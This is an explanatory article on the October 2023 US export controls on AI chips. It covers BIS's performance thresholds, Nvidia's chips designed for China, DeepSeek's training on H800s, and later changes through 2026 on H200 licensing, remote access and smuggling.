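# The October 2023 US export controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools

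## What the 2023 rules replaced, and why

The October 2023 US export controls limit which AI chips and chipmaking tools companies may sell to China and a number of other countries without the US government's permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls on civilian and dual-use goods, released them on October 17, 2023. They revised the first broad US controls of this kind, which BIS had released on October 7, 2022. By November 2022, Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had a product for Chinese customers that fell outside the first rule, and much of the 2023 revision was an attempt to close that gap.

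### How the controls work

Most goods leave the United States without a license. For the rest, the exporter has to apply to BIS for one. BIS lists sensitive goods in the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. In 3A090, the ECCN that covers AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for finished items and components. Chipmaking equipment falls under 3B. Entries describe goods by their technical properties, not by brand name, so a chip designer can check in advance whether a planned product will need a license.

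A company that needs a license may still be able to export, depending on how BIS treats its application. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve, and under a presumption of approval it does the reverse. In October 2022, most applications to sell the listed chips to China faced a presumption of denial, which in practice came close to a ban.

In the October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) gave mainly military reasons for singling out these chips. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning and logistics, to run autonomous systems for electronic warfare and radar, and to improve the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens. The same chips are used to train chatbots and run weather models, but BIS pointed to "military-civil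 fusion", China's policy of removing barriers between civilian research and the defense industry. The policy makes it hard to tell which goods will end up in a weapons program, which weakens any control that depends on what the exporter knows about the buyer's plans, but not a control on the chip itself.

Chipmaking tools came under the same rule because a limit on buying chips achieves little if the buyer can make them. BIS wrote that the ability to make such chips inside China would itself be against US interests.

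A year later, the emphasis had moved to large AI models. In its October 2023 chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) argued that the most capable models could help design weapons of mass destruction and could be used for target recognition, missile guidance and cyberattacks. BIS described much of this as potential, so the case for the controls rests partly on a forecast of AI's military uses.

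### The October 2022 test and the chips built to pass it

The first version of ECCN 3A090 took effect on October 21, 2022. It applied to China, and BIS added Macau in January 2023. A chip fell under it only if it met both of these conditions:

- an interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which the chip exchanges data with other chips, of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, counting all inputs and outputs in both directions;
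- a processing score of 4,800 or more.

The threshold of 600 gigabytes per second did not include traffic between the chip and its volatile memory. The processing score was the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. In BIS's example, a chip that performed 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers scored 4,800 (600 × 8). A chip that performed 300 trillion per second on 16-bit numbers got the same score. If a chip handled several number formats, the highest score counted.

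Bandwidth was a reasonable thing to measure. Developers train large models on hundreds or thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results, so a chip with slow links sits idle part of the time. But 3A090 required a license only for chips that met both the processing and bandwidth thresholds, so a chip with ten times the threshold processing score and a bandwidth of 599 GB/s didn't need one under that rule.

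Before BIS released the 2022 rule, it sent letters to Nvidia and other companies restricting certain AI chip exports, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). Hetzner's *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans* (2023) recounts that hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue were at stake. On November 8, 2022, Euronews (2022) carried a Reuters story about the A800, a new Nvidia chip for China that had gone into production in the third quarter. The A800 was modeled on the A100, but its bandwidth was 400 GB/s, while the A100's was 600 GB/s, exactly at the threshold. The other main specifications were the same or nearly the same, according to reports collected in HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban on Chip Exports*.

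Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 "meets the U.S. Government's clear test" and that customers could not program it to exceed the limit. The entry also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the higher rate, so a software lock that a buyer could undo would not have been enough to exempt the chip.

Nvidia then did the same with the A100's successor, the H100. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek bought the resulting chip, the H800. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a paper by DeepSeek engineers (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), gives a bandwidth of 400 GB/s for the H800 and 900 GB/s for the H100. Nvidia also reduced the chip's speed on 64-bit numbers, which matter a good deal for physics simulations but very little for training AI.

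All of this was legal, and the market leader had met BIS's rule by changing essentially one number. In the 2023 chip rule, BIS reported having learned that certain chips the 2022 limits did not cover could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those they did. The passage names no product and gives no measurement. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, linked it to the chips that Nvidia and others had designed to stay below the thresholds. *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls*, a commentary by Emily Benson for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), named the A800 and H800 as the main targets, along with Intel's Gaudi2. BIS responded by dropping bandwidth from the test and judging chips by their processing power and how densely they pack it.

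BIS also complained, citing open-source reporting, that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers outside China. The speech-recognition company iFlytek, for instance, had rented access to A100s through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. The 2023 rules addressed the purchases by covering more countries and the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, but BIS only asked for comments on cloud rental.

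### Was the H800 really "nearly comparable"?

The best public evidence on this point came fourteen months after the finding, in DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text). The model has 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The full run took 2.788 million GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour). Pre-training, the main stage, took 2.664 million of them, or about 54 days on 2,048 chips. On DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading US models of 2024.

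The slow links were a real nuisance all the same. V3 is a "mixture of experts": the network contains many sub-networks, and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek spread these experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens had to travel between machines, and the engineers found that communication would take roughly as long as computation. They dealt with this in several ways:

- They wrote a training schedule called DualPipe, which feeds data in from both ends of the chain of chips, so that the chips compute on one batch while another is in transit.
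- They allowed each token to visit at most four servers.
- They set aside up to 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each chip for moving data.
- They avoided tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits a single calculation across several chips and needs very fast links between them.

The export rule explains only part of this effort. Zhao and colleagues say the H800's reduced bandwidth ruled out tensor parallelism in training. But the four-server limit deals with the network between servers, which Nvidia had not slowed for China. That network gave each chip 50 GB/s, and the H800's links inside a server were about four times as fast. On an H100 the internal links would be about nine times as fast as the network, so a team with unrestricted chips would have met the same bottleneck between servers and had more reason to work around it.

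DeepSeek published no matching run on H100s, so outsiders can't measure the penalty. They also can't infer much about the chip from the low number of GPU-hours, because most of the saving came from the model's design. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses every parameter for every token, takes 2,448 billion.

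The report's cost figure of $5.576 million is the GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek states that it leaves out all earlier research and trial runs. Because the figure covers only one successful run, a company starting from nothing could not have built V3 for that sum.

Even with those limits, the case supports BIS. Skilled engineers trained a model close to the best of its day on the H800, a chip that Nvidia could sell to China without a license until October 2023. The case is much weaker evidence that the 2023 rules failed, though people have used it that way, because those rules restricted the H800 itself. Restrictions may also have limited how many chips DeepSeek could use. Its engineers wrote that they had designed the network for up to 16,384 chips but deployed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints", which they did not specify.

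Bandwidth can matter a great deal once a model is in service and has to answer users quickly. Zhao and colleagues calculated that with 50 GB/s per chip, the time spent moving data would limit V3 to about 67 tokens per second for each user. With the 900 GB/s links of Nvidia's later GB200 system, the limit would rise to about 1,200. They call the higher figure purely theoretical, and the calculation doesn't compare an H800 server with an H100 server, but it still shows why a regulator might have chosen bandwidth as a criterion.

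### The package of October 17, 2023

BIS released three rules together. The chip rule (88 FR 73458) and the tool rule (88 FR 73424) appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on October 25. A third rule, published on October 19, added 13 Chinese entities to the Entity List, a list of organizations that may not receive certain goods without a license. The chip and tool rules were interim final rules, which can take effect before the agency has addressed public comments. They generally took effect on November 17, and the comment period ran to December 18.

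A month is a short time to study such complex rules, and companies had already complained about the haste in 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that delaying the 2022 rule by six months would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. A one-month delay raised the same concern, particularly because, according to CSIS, Washington had briefed Chinese officials on the changes beforehand.

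On the day of the release, Nvidia (2023) told the US securities regulator that the new test covered products including the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and RTX 4090, and any system containing them, such as its DGX and HGX servers. The inclusion of the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, illustrates how much further the new test reached than the old one.

On October 23 the government told Nvidia that the rule took effect immediately for some of these products. Export Compliance Daily reported that the notice covered products that were designed or marketed for data centers and had a total processing performance (the new version of the processing score) of 4,800 or more. Nvidia named the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S. This second list did not include the L40 or the RTX 4090. BIS declined to comment on the change.

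The October 23 notice was probably meant to stop a rush of shipments to China. On November 1, Fortune (2023) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the rules could cancel $5 billion of Chinese orders for advanced chips. According to the Journal, Nvidia had already filled its Chinese orders for 2023 and was pushing to deliver some of the 2024 orders before the mid-November deadline. The notice blocked those early deliveries for the most important chips.

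In both October filings, Nvidia told investors that it expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results because demand elsewhere was so strong. By November 21, it was warning that sales to China and other affected destinations would "decline significantly", as King (2023) reported in *Nvidia warns that sales to destinations like China*. The two statements are compatible because chips were in short supply, so Nvidia could sell to other buyers the chips it could no longer sell there.

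The rules as published contained mistakes, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) corrected in 89 FR 23876, effective April 4, 2024. According to *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, BIS had left out a paragraph covering computers that contain the less powerful controlled chips, and had unintentionally dropped masks for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced method of printing chips, from one of the controls on US persons. BIS also made more substantive changes. It split License Exception NAC, which lets some controlled chips ship without a license, into two exceptions, only one of which requires advance notice to BIS. It extended the presumption of denial to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate, although less sensitive chips now got a case-by-case review. It also clarified that parts destined for Chinese-made chipmaking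 equipment need a license when they first leave the country, according to its *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* (2024).

Exporters had been asking how to determine where a company has its headquarters and what makes a chip "designed or marketed for use in a datacenter". Akin Gump noted that BIS still had not explained either.

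## How the rule decides which chips are controlled

Under the 2023 rule, an exporter classifies an AI chip by its total computing power and its computing power per unit of chip area. The exporter also has to judge whether the chip is meant for data centers.

### Measuring a chip

Total processing performance (TPP) is the processing score of 2022 with a tighter definition. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives this formula, with the result added up over all the processing units on the chip:

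TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate (D = A × B + C) is the basic step in running a neural network. Datasheets count it as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. In practice, the calculation is much the same as in 2022, multiplying the advertised number of operations per second by the bit length of the multiplication's inputs.

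Only "dense" operations count toward TPP. In its datasheets, Nvidia often advertises a "sparse" speed, which applies when the chip can skip half of the values in a calculation because they are zero. The sparse speed is twice the dense speed, so using it would double the TPP.

The second number is performance density (PD):

PD = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

A die is a single piece of silicon. The applicable area covers only logic dies with non-planar transistors, whose channels rise above the surface of the silicon. Manufacturers typically use these transistors at 16 nanometers and below. According to CSET, a Commerce Department official said in November 2023 that the area includes the whole logic die, with its caches (small built-in memories), but not separate memory stacks. A designer therefore can't lower a chip's density by adding separate memory or a die with older,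 planar transistors to the package.

A manufacturer also cannot escape the limits by dividing a processor into smaller chips and mounting them on one circuit board, because exporters must calculate TPP and PD for the board as a whole. Suppose two identical chips each have a TPP of 1,500 and a PD of 4, which puts each below every limit on its own. Together they have a TPP of 3,000 and still a PD of 4, since the area doubles along with the performance, so the board is controlled. A server needs a license if any one chip inside it exceeds the upper limits, but BIS does not calculate totals for the whole server.

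### The limits

ECCN 3A090 has two classes, and a chip belongs to a class if it meets either of the conditions listed for it.

| Class | TPP | PD |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

CSET thinks officials wanted to lower the old threshold of 4,800 to 1,600 to stop Chinese companies from training large models on larger numbers of weaker chips. A limit of 1,600 alone would also have covered discontinued data center chips and ordinary gaming chips. Density helps distinguish these from the chips officials wanted to control, because newer designs and manufacturing processes generally fit more computing power into each square millimeter.

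### Data center chips and License Exception NAC

The limits in the table apply in full only to chips "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". Other chips are exempt below a TPP of 4,800, whatever their performance density. CSET expects BIS and companies' lawyers to look for data center features, such as a socket for high-bandwidth connections, and to read press releases and datasheets. Either design or marketing is enough, so a company could subject a gaming card to the stricter limits by advertising it for data centers.

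The data center test also determines which controlled chips qualify for License Exception NAC (Notified Advanced Computing). Data center chips in 3A090.a need an ordinary license to go to China, but those in 3A090.b can use the exception, as can gaming chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more.

To use the exception for China, the exporter needs a written purchase order and must notify BIS before the first shipment under that order. BIS and other agencies then have 25 calendar days to review the notification. If they do not object, the exporter gets a confirmation number and can ship. The exception does not cover military buyers or military uses. CSET describes the procedure as an "expedited license" and says the standard of review is unknown. BIS expected about 3,000 notifications a year and 200 additional license applications, so it evidently meant most of the new requests to go through the exception.

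### Worked examples

The table below applies the test to six Nvidia chips. It uses commonly reported die areas and Nvidia's published dense speeds at 8 bits, except for the H20, whose speed is also a reported figure.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | TPP | Die area (mm²) | PD | Result for China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | 3A090.a, license |
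| H800 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a, license |
| L40S | 733 | 5,864 | 609 | 9.6 | 3A090.a, license |
| L40 | 362 | 2,896 | 609 | 4.8 | 3A090.b, NAC |
| RTX 4090 | 661 | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | 3A090.a, NAC (gaming chip) |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.91 | not controlled |

The A100 is only 4 percent over the upper TPP limit and 2 percent over the upper PD limit. If Nvidia had slowed it by 4 percent, its TPP of about 4,792 and PD of 5.80 would have moved it down to 3A090.b but not out of the controls. The H800 is more than three times over both upper limits, and its slow links no longer affect whether it is controlled.

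The L40S, L40 and RTX 4090 all use the same die design. BIS uses the highest speed that the manufacturer claims in its own documents, so products with the same die design can end up in different classes. Nvidia rates the L40S at twice the L40's speed, which puts the L40S over both upper limits and leaves the L40 under both. The RTX 4090 is nearly as fast as the L40S, but it qualifies for NAC because Nvidia sells it to gamers. The government's notice of October 23, 2023 brought the rule forward for data center products with a TPP of at least 4,800, so it covered the L40S but not the other two.

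CSET checked more than 100 chips and found that the new test covered many more of them than the old one, including fast gaming chips and slower data center chips that are not needed to train frontier models. It could not calculate the performance density of some chips because it could not find their die area. Resellers may have the same problem, although a chip's designer knows its die area.

### The H20

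Within weeks of the rule's release, there were reports of three new Nvidia chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2. The H20 was the most powerful. It was well short of the limits for 3A090.a, with less than half the required TPP under the first condition and less than half the density under the second. The limits for 3A090.b were much closer:

- Its density of 2.91 satisfied the first condition, but its TPP of 2,368 was 32 points below the minimum of 2,400, a margin of 1.3 percent.
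- Its TPP satisfied the second condition, but its density was 9 percent below the minimum of 3.2.

The H20 would have needed a notification if it had delivered the same performance on a die of 740 square millimeters or less, because its density would have reached 3.2. Its die is larger because Nvidia used the H100's Hopper die with much of its computing capacity switched off, and the disabled parts still count toward the die area.

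By their reported specifications, the two smaller chips were also just under the limits. The L20 had a density of about 3.14 (the limit is 3.2), and the L2 had a TPP of about 1,544 (the limit is 1,600). Nvidia had designed its chips for China around the published limits, as it did with the A800 and H800, but this time it had to give up a great deal of computing power. An H800 has 6.7 times the TPP of an H20.

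### Why BIS chose these measures

BIS's reasoning starts from the claim that developers can work around slow links between chips, as DeepSeek later did with the H800.

The rule depends on total computing power being a good guide to a chip's usefulness for training. Arithmetic supports this, because training a given model on a given amount of text takes a roughly fixed number of operations. A chip with half the speed therefore needs about twice as long, provided that memory and links keep up. On that basis, matching the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for its V3 model would take about 13,700 H20s.

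The last step, the density limit, is the weakest part of the case. BIS wrote that it prevents the workaround of "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". But data center chips with a TPP below 1,600 are free of the 3A090 limits at any density, and a buyer of H20s can still connect thousands of them. If engineers can work around slow links, they can also get useful work out of many weak chips. The limit makes this workaround expensive but doesn't prevent it. A buyer who replaces one H800 with seven H20s has to pay for seven times as much silicon, along with more servers, networking and electricity. The higher cost per unit of computing power is still a real obstacle for a company that wants to train the largest models.

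A more serious objection is that the test leaves out memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads data from its own memory. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and when it serves one user at a time, this often takes longer than the calculations. The H20 can read about 4,000 gigabytes per second and the H800 about 3,350, so the H20 could read through a 70-gigabyte model 57 times per second and the H800 48 times. The H20 could therefore generate text for a single user slightly faster than the H800, despite having less than a sixth of its TPP. With many users at once, computing power matters more and the H800 is faster. BIS's stated concern in 2023 was training, which may explain the omission, but many of the military uses it listed involve running models.

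The exemption for gaming chips is also becoming outdated, because the chips keep getting faster while the limit stays the same. BIS exempted gaming chips with a TPP below 4,800 so that the rule would not catch more and more of them over time. Nvidia responded to the rule with a slower chip for China, the RTX 4090 D, which has a TPP of about 4,700. In 2025 it released the RTX 5090 D for China with a TPP of about 4,750, compared with about 6,700 for the standard RTX 5090.

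Any fixed limit encourages companies to design products just below it, but companies need fixed limits to know what they may sell. To address this, BIS said it would review the limits regularly.

### A proposal to limit clusters in hardware

BIS also considered allowing exports of powerful chips if something in the hardware stopped buyers from combining too many of them. In the 2023 rule, it asked the public for technical proposals. In the example it gave, a product could contain up to 256 AI accelerators with fast links among themselves, but could communicate with the outside at no more than 1 GB/s in at least one direction. Each device would identify itself to the others with a cryptographic signature, and a tamperproof part of the chip would store the keys. BIS asked how hard such a scheme would be to circumvent, what it would cost, how long it would take to develop and whether anyone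 would buy the products.

Limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips would restrict training more than use. Answering users' questions means sending out text, which uses very little bandwidth, while training across several groups means exchanging updates to the whole model. DeepSeek's network gave each chip 50 GB/s, or 12,800 GB/s for 256 chips, so a limit of 1 GB/s for all 256 chips would rule out its method of training.

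A single group of 256 H800s could still, in principle, have completed V3's pre-training in about 14 months, compared with 54 days on the full cluster. Developers could also let each group train alone for longer between exchanges. At 1 GB/s, sending a full copy of V3's parameters at 16 bits takes about 22 minutes, which is too slow to do after every training step but feasible a few times a day.

BIS had still not adopted such an exemption when it eased its policy on more powerful chips in January 2026. The new conditions include laboratory tests and checks on customers, but no technical limit on how many chips a buyer can connect.

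### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia sold the H20 in China without a license until April 2025. The government then told the company that it needed one for the H20 and for any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The H20 was still below the TPP and density limits, so officials returned to interconnect bandwidth, which BIS had dropped as a measure in 2023, and added memory bandwidth, which BIS had left out. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold H20 stock and purchase commitments.

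The government reversed its policy within months. In July 2025, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licenses, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October.

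On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the US would allow sales of a much stronger Nvidia chip, the H200, and of AMD's MI325X in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on January 15. It did not change the limits in 3A090, so these chips still need a license. But if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, BIS now reviews license applications for China and Macau case by case instead of presuming denial.

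The figures in Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* show how closely the new limits fit the chips the government wanted to allow. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. The MI325X has about 20,800 and 6,000 GB/s, which puts it 1 percent below the TPP limit. Nvidia's newer B200, with roughly 36,000 and about 8,000 GB/s, exceeds both limits.

The H200 has the same TPP as the H800, the chip that BIS had set out to stop in 2023. It also has the full 900 GB/s links that Nvidia removed from the H800, and faster memory. BIS attached conditions to the sales:

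- The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay orders from American customers.
- The total TPP of a product's exports to China and Macau must not exceed half of the total that the manufacturer has shipped to US customers.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment.
- The buyer must screen remote users, and the chips must not go to military users.

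The second condition excludes chips designed only for China, since they have no US shipments to be compared with. The case-by-case policy also applies only to exports from the United States, while chips sent to China directly from another country still face a presumption of denial. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) explains that because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, the chips must first enter the United States, where the government collects the 25 percent as a tariff.

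Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to speed up the approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Yet in July 2026 he told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached China or Hong Kong, Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

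The main obstacle by this time was the Chinese government, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on US technology. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August under Chinese import licenses, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company reportedly had US permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

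On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter ending October 25 but was no longer shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia also left Chinese data center revenue out of its forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

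Reuters had reported earlier that month that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports. That number is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in Nvidia's accounts, which would come to $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Most of the stored chips therefore can't have been part of that quarter's sales.

BIS has since applied TPP to whole data centers as well as single chips. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license for controlled chips when the exporter knows they will go to a data center that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is the computing power of about 760 H200s.

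## Which countries, companies and contract chipmakers are covered

The license requirement for a controlled chip also depends on where it is going and who is buying it. Until November 2023, the requirement applied only to China and Macau. The chip rule extended it to 43 more countries and to companies with a Chinese parent anywhere else in the world. It also tightened the rules for contract chipmakers such as Taiwan's TSMC, which make chips that other companies design.

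### Forty-three more countries

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. The chip rule's license requirement applies to D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran). According to CSET, most of the added countries are in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. Israel is in D:4 and Cyprus in D:5, but both are exempt because they also belong to A:6, a group of countries friendly to the United States.

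The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls beyond China because of diversion, in which a chip sold legally to one country ends up in another. It wrote that it was most worried about countries with commercial and research ties to China in AI. CSET found that, among the 43 countries, Chinese AI researchers publish most often with colleagues in Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. CSIS pointed to an unusual rise in chip trade by Kyrgyzstan, which had previously traded few chips.

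But BIS had drawn up these country groups for other purposes, and they were only a rough guide to smuggling routes. None of the three included Singapore or Malaysia, where investigators later pursued some of the largest suspected smuggling cases.

The table shows the policy of October 2023 for chips that need an ordinary license, such as Nvidia's H100.

| Destination | Buyer with headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country | Any other buyer |
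|---|---|---|
| Macau and D:5 countries | License, presumption of denial | License, presumption of denial |
| D:1 and D:4 countries | License, presumption of denial | License, presumption of approval |
| All other countries, including Israel and Cyprus | License, case-by-case review | No license |

In CSET's examples, BIS would probably refuse an H100 for a Saudi subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, but approve the same chip for a Saudi subsidiary of the French cloud company OVHcloud. It would review an H100 for a German subsidiary of Tencent, another Chinese company, case by case. The corrections of April 2024 changed the Tencent example by extending the presumption of denial to Chinese companies everywhere.

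The weaker chips and gaming chips that qualified for License Exception NAC were much easier to sell. A Baidu subsidiary in Vietnam could buy an RTX 4090 without a license or a notification.

### The headquarters test

Under the headquarters test, a company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. Tencent's German subsidiary therefore counts as Chinese, although the 2022 rule treated it as a buyer in Germany. The exporter needs a license if it knows that such a company is a party to the sale, whether as purchaser, intermediate consignee or end user. CSET says BIS had never before used a buyer's headquarters to prevent circumvention.

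BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries" and training their models there. The headquarters test stops those that buy openly, but it doesn't cover ownership, so a Singaporean company with Chinese shareholders can pass. It also depends on what the exporter knows, which gives a dishonest buyer a reason to use a middleman. CSIS noted accusations that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, had obtained banned parts through intermediaries.

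The test also did not cover renting. CSET pointed out in 2023 that Chinese companies could still rent controlled chips from cloud providers headquartered elsewhere, including American ones.

### Renting chips abroad

The gap came from the legal meaning of "export". BIS said in a 2009 opinion that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company in Shanghai can train a model on chips in Jakarta without the chips leaving Indonesia.

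In 2023, BIS sought comments on regulations that included a duty for cloud providers to check who their customers are. By 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* was calling cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that could not import the chips. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. Blackwell is the generation after the H200, and China could not buy those chips at all.

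On January 12, 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote use of controlled goods, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. IAPS, a think tank that supports the bill, argued in its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defined cloud services too narrowly.

The administration then acted by regulation. Its November 2026 rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies set a limit of 12 million TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," said a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips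 in overseas data centres*).

The rule regulates the supply of chips to a data center, and leaves the rental itself alone. Morrison Foerster explains several provisions that make the license requirement harder to avoid:

- Operators must add together data centers that share work over a network.
- The requirement also applies if an operator starts serving Chinese customers after the chips arrive.
- Suppliers can't rely on the *de minimis* level, the share of controlled US content below which a foreign-made product normally escapes US control.

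Data centers that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. Stan reports an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

INF Tech's 2,300 chips would total more than 80 million TPP, about seven times the limit. A single customer with 750 H200s, just under the limit, could still repeat the pre-training of DeepSeek's V3 in about five months. The customer could go faster by renting from several unconnected data centers, although splitting a training run between them would be difficult.

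### Smuggling

Estimates of smuggling are very uncertain because researchers have to work from court cases, resellers' advertisements and press reports. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

More recent figures come from individual investigations. In November 2026, prosecutors charged a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each server held eight chips, as is common, the servers would have held about 7,300 in total.

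The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia. US officials suspect it of also diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to the official timeline in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's sites.

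Singapore's police found no offence but warned Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, and barred her from returning to the country, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Investigations continue in both countries. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to her.

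A headline shown with The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* links those ties to more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China. That total is not a measure of smuggling, since renting chips abroad to Chinese customers was legal for most of this period.

BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List on November 23, 2026 (Liang, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, 2026). According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), one of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly said the Commerce Department had acted late, and President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

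Putting a buyer on a US blacklist does not guarantee that chips stop reaching it. Yang (2026) reported in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* that universities in China had obtained Nvidia chips while on the blacklist.

### What contract chipmakers have to check

Most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, outside ordinary US jurisdiction. BIS controls these chips through the foreign direct product rule, which covers a foreign-made item if the manufacturer used certain US technology, software or equipment. All advanced chip factories use some American tools. The 2022 version applied to AI chips going to China and Macau, and the 2023 chip rule extended it to the newly covered countries. An H100 shipped directly from Taiwan to Saudi Arabia therefore needs the same US license as one shipped from California.

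A Chinese company can also get an advanced chip by designing one and paying a foundry (a contract chipmaker) to produce it. BIS controls this by treating the design file as an export. If a company that fails the headquarters test designs a chip above the limits with American design software, it needs a license to send the file to a foundry anywhere in the world. Chip designers depend heavily on such software.

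CSET describes this mainly as a way to make foundries more careful. A foundry can't automatically calculate a chip's TPP or performance density from the design file, so it relies on what the customer tells it. If the customer lies, the foundry may take part in a violation. BIS therefore added a red flag, a warning sign that obliges a company to investigate before proceeding. It applies when the design files indicate a product that has more than 50 billion transistors and uses high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory beside the processor in most AI chips.

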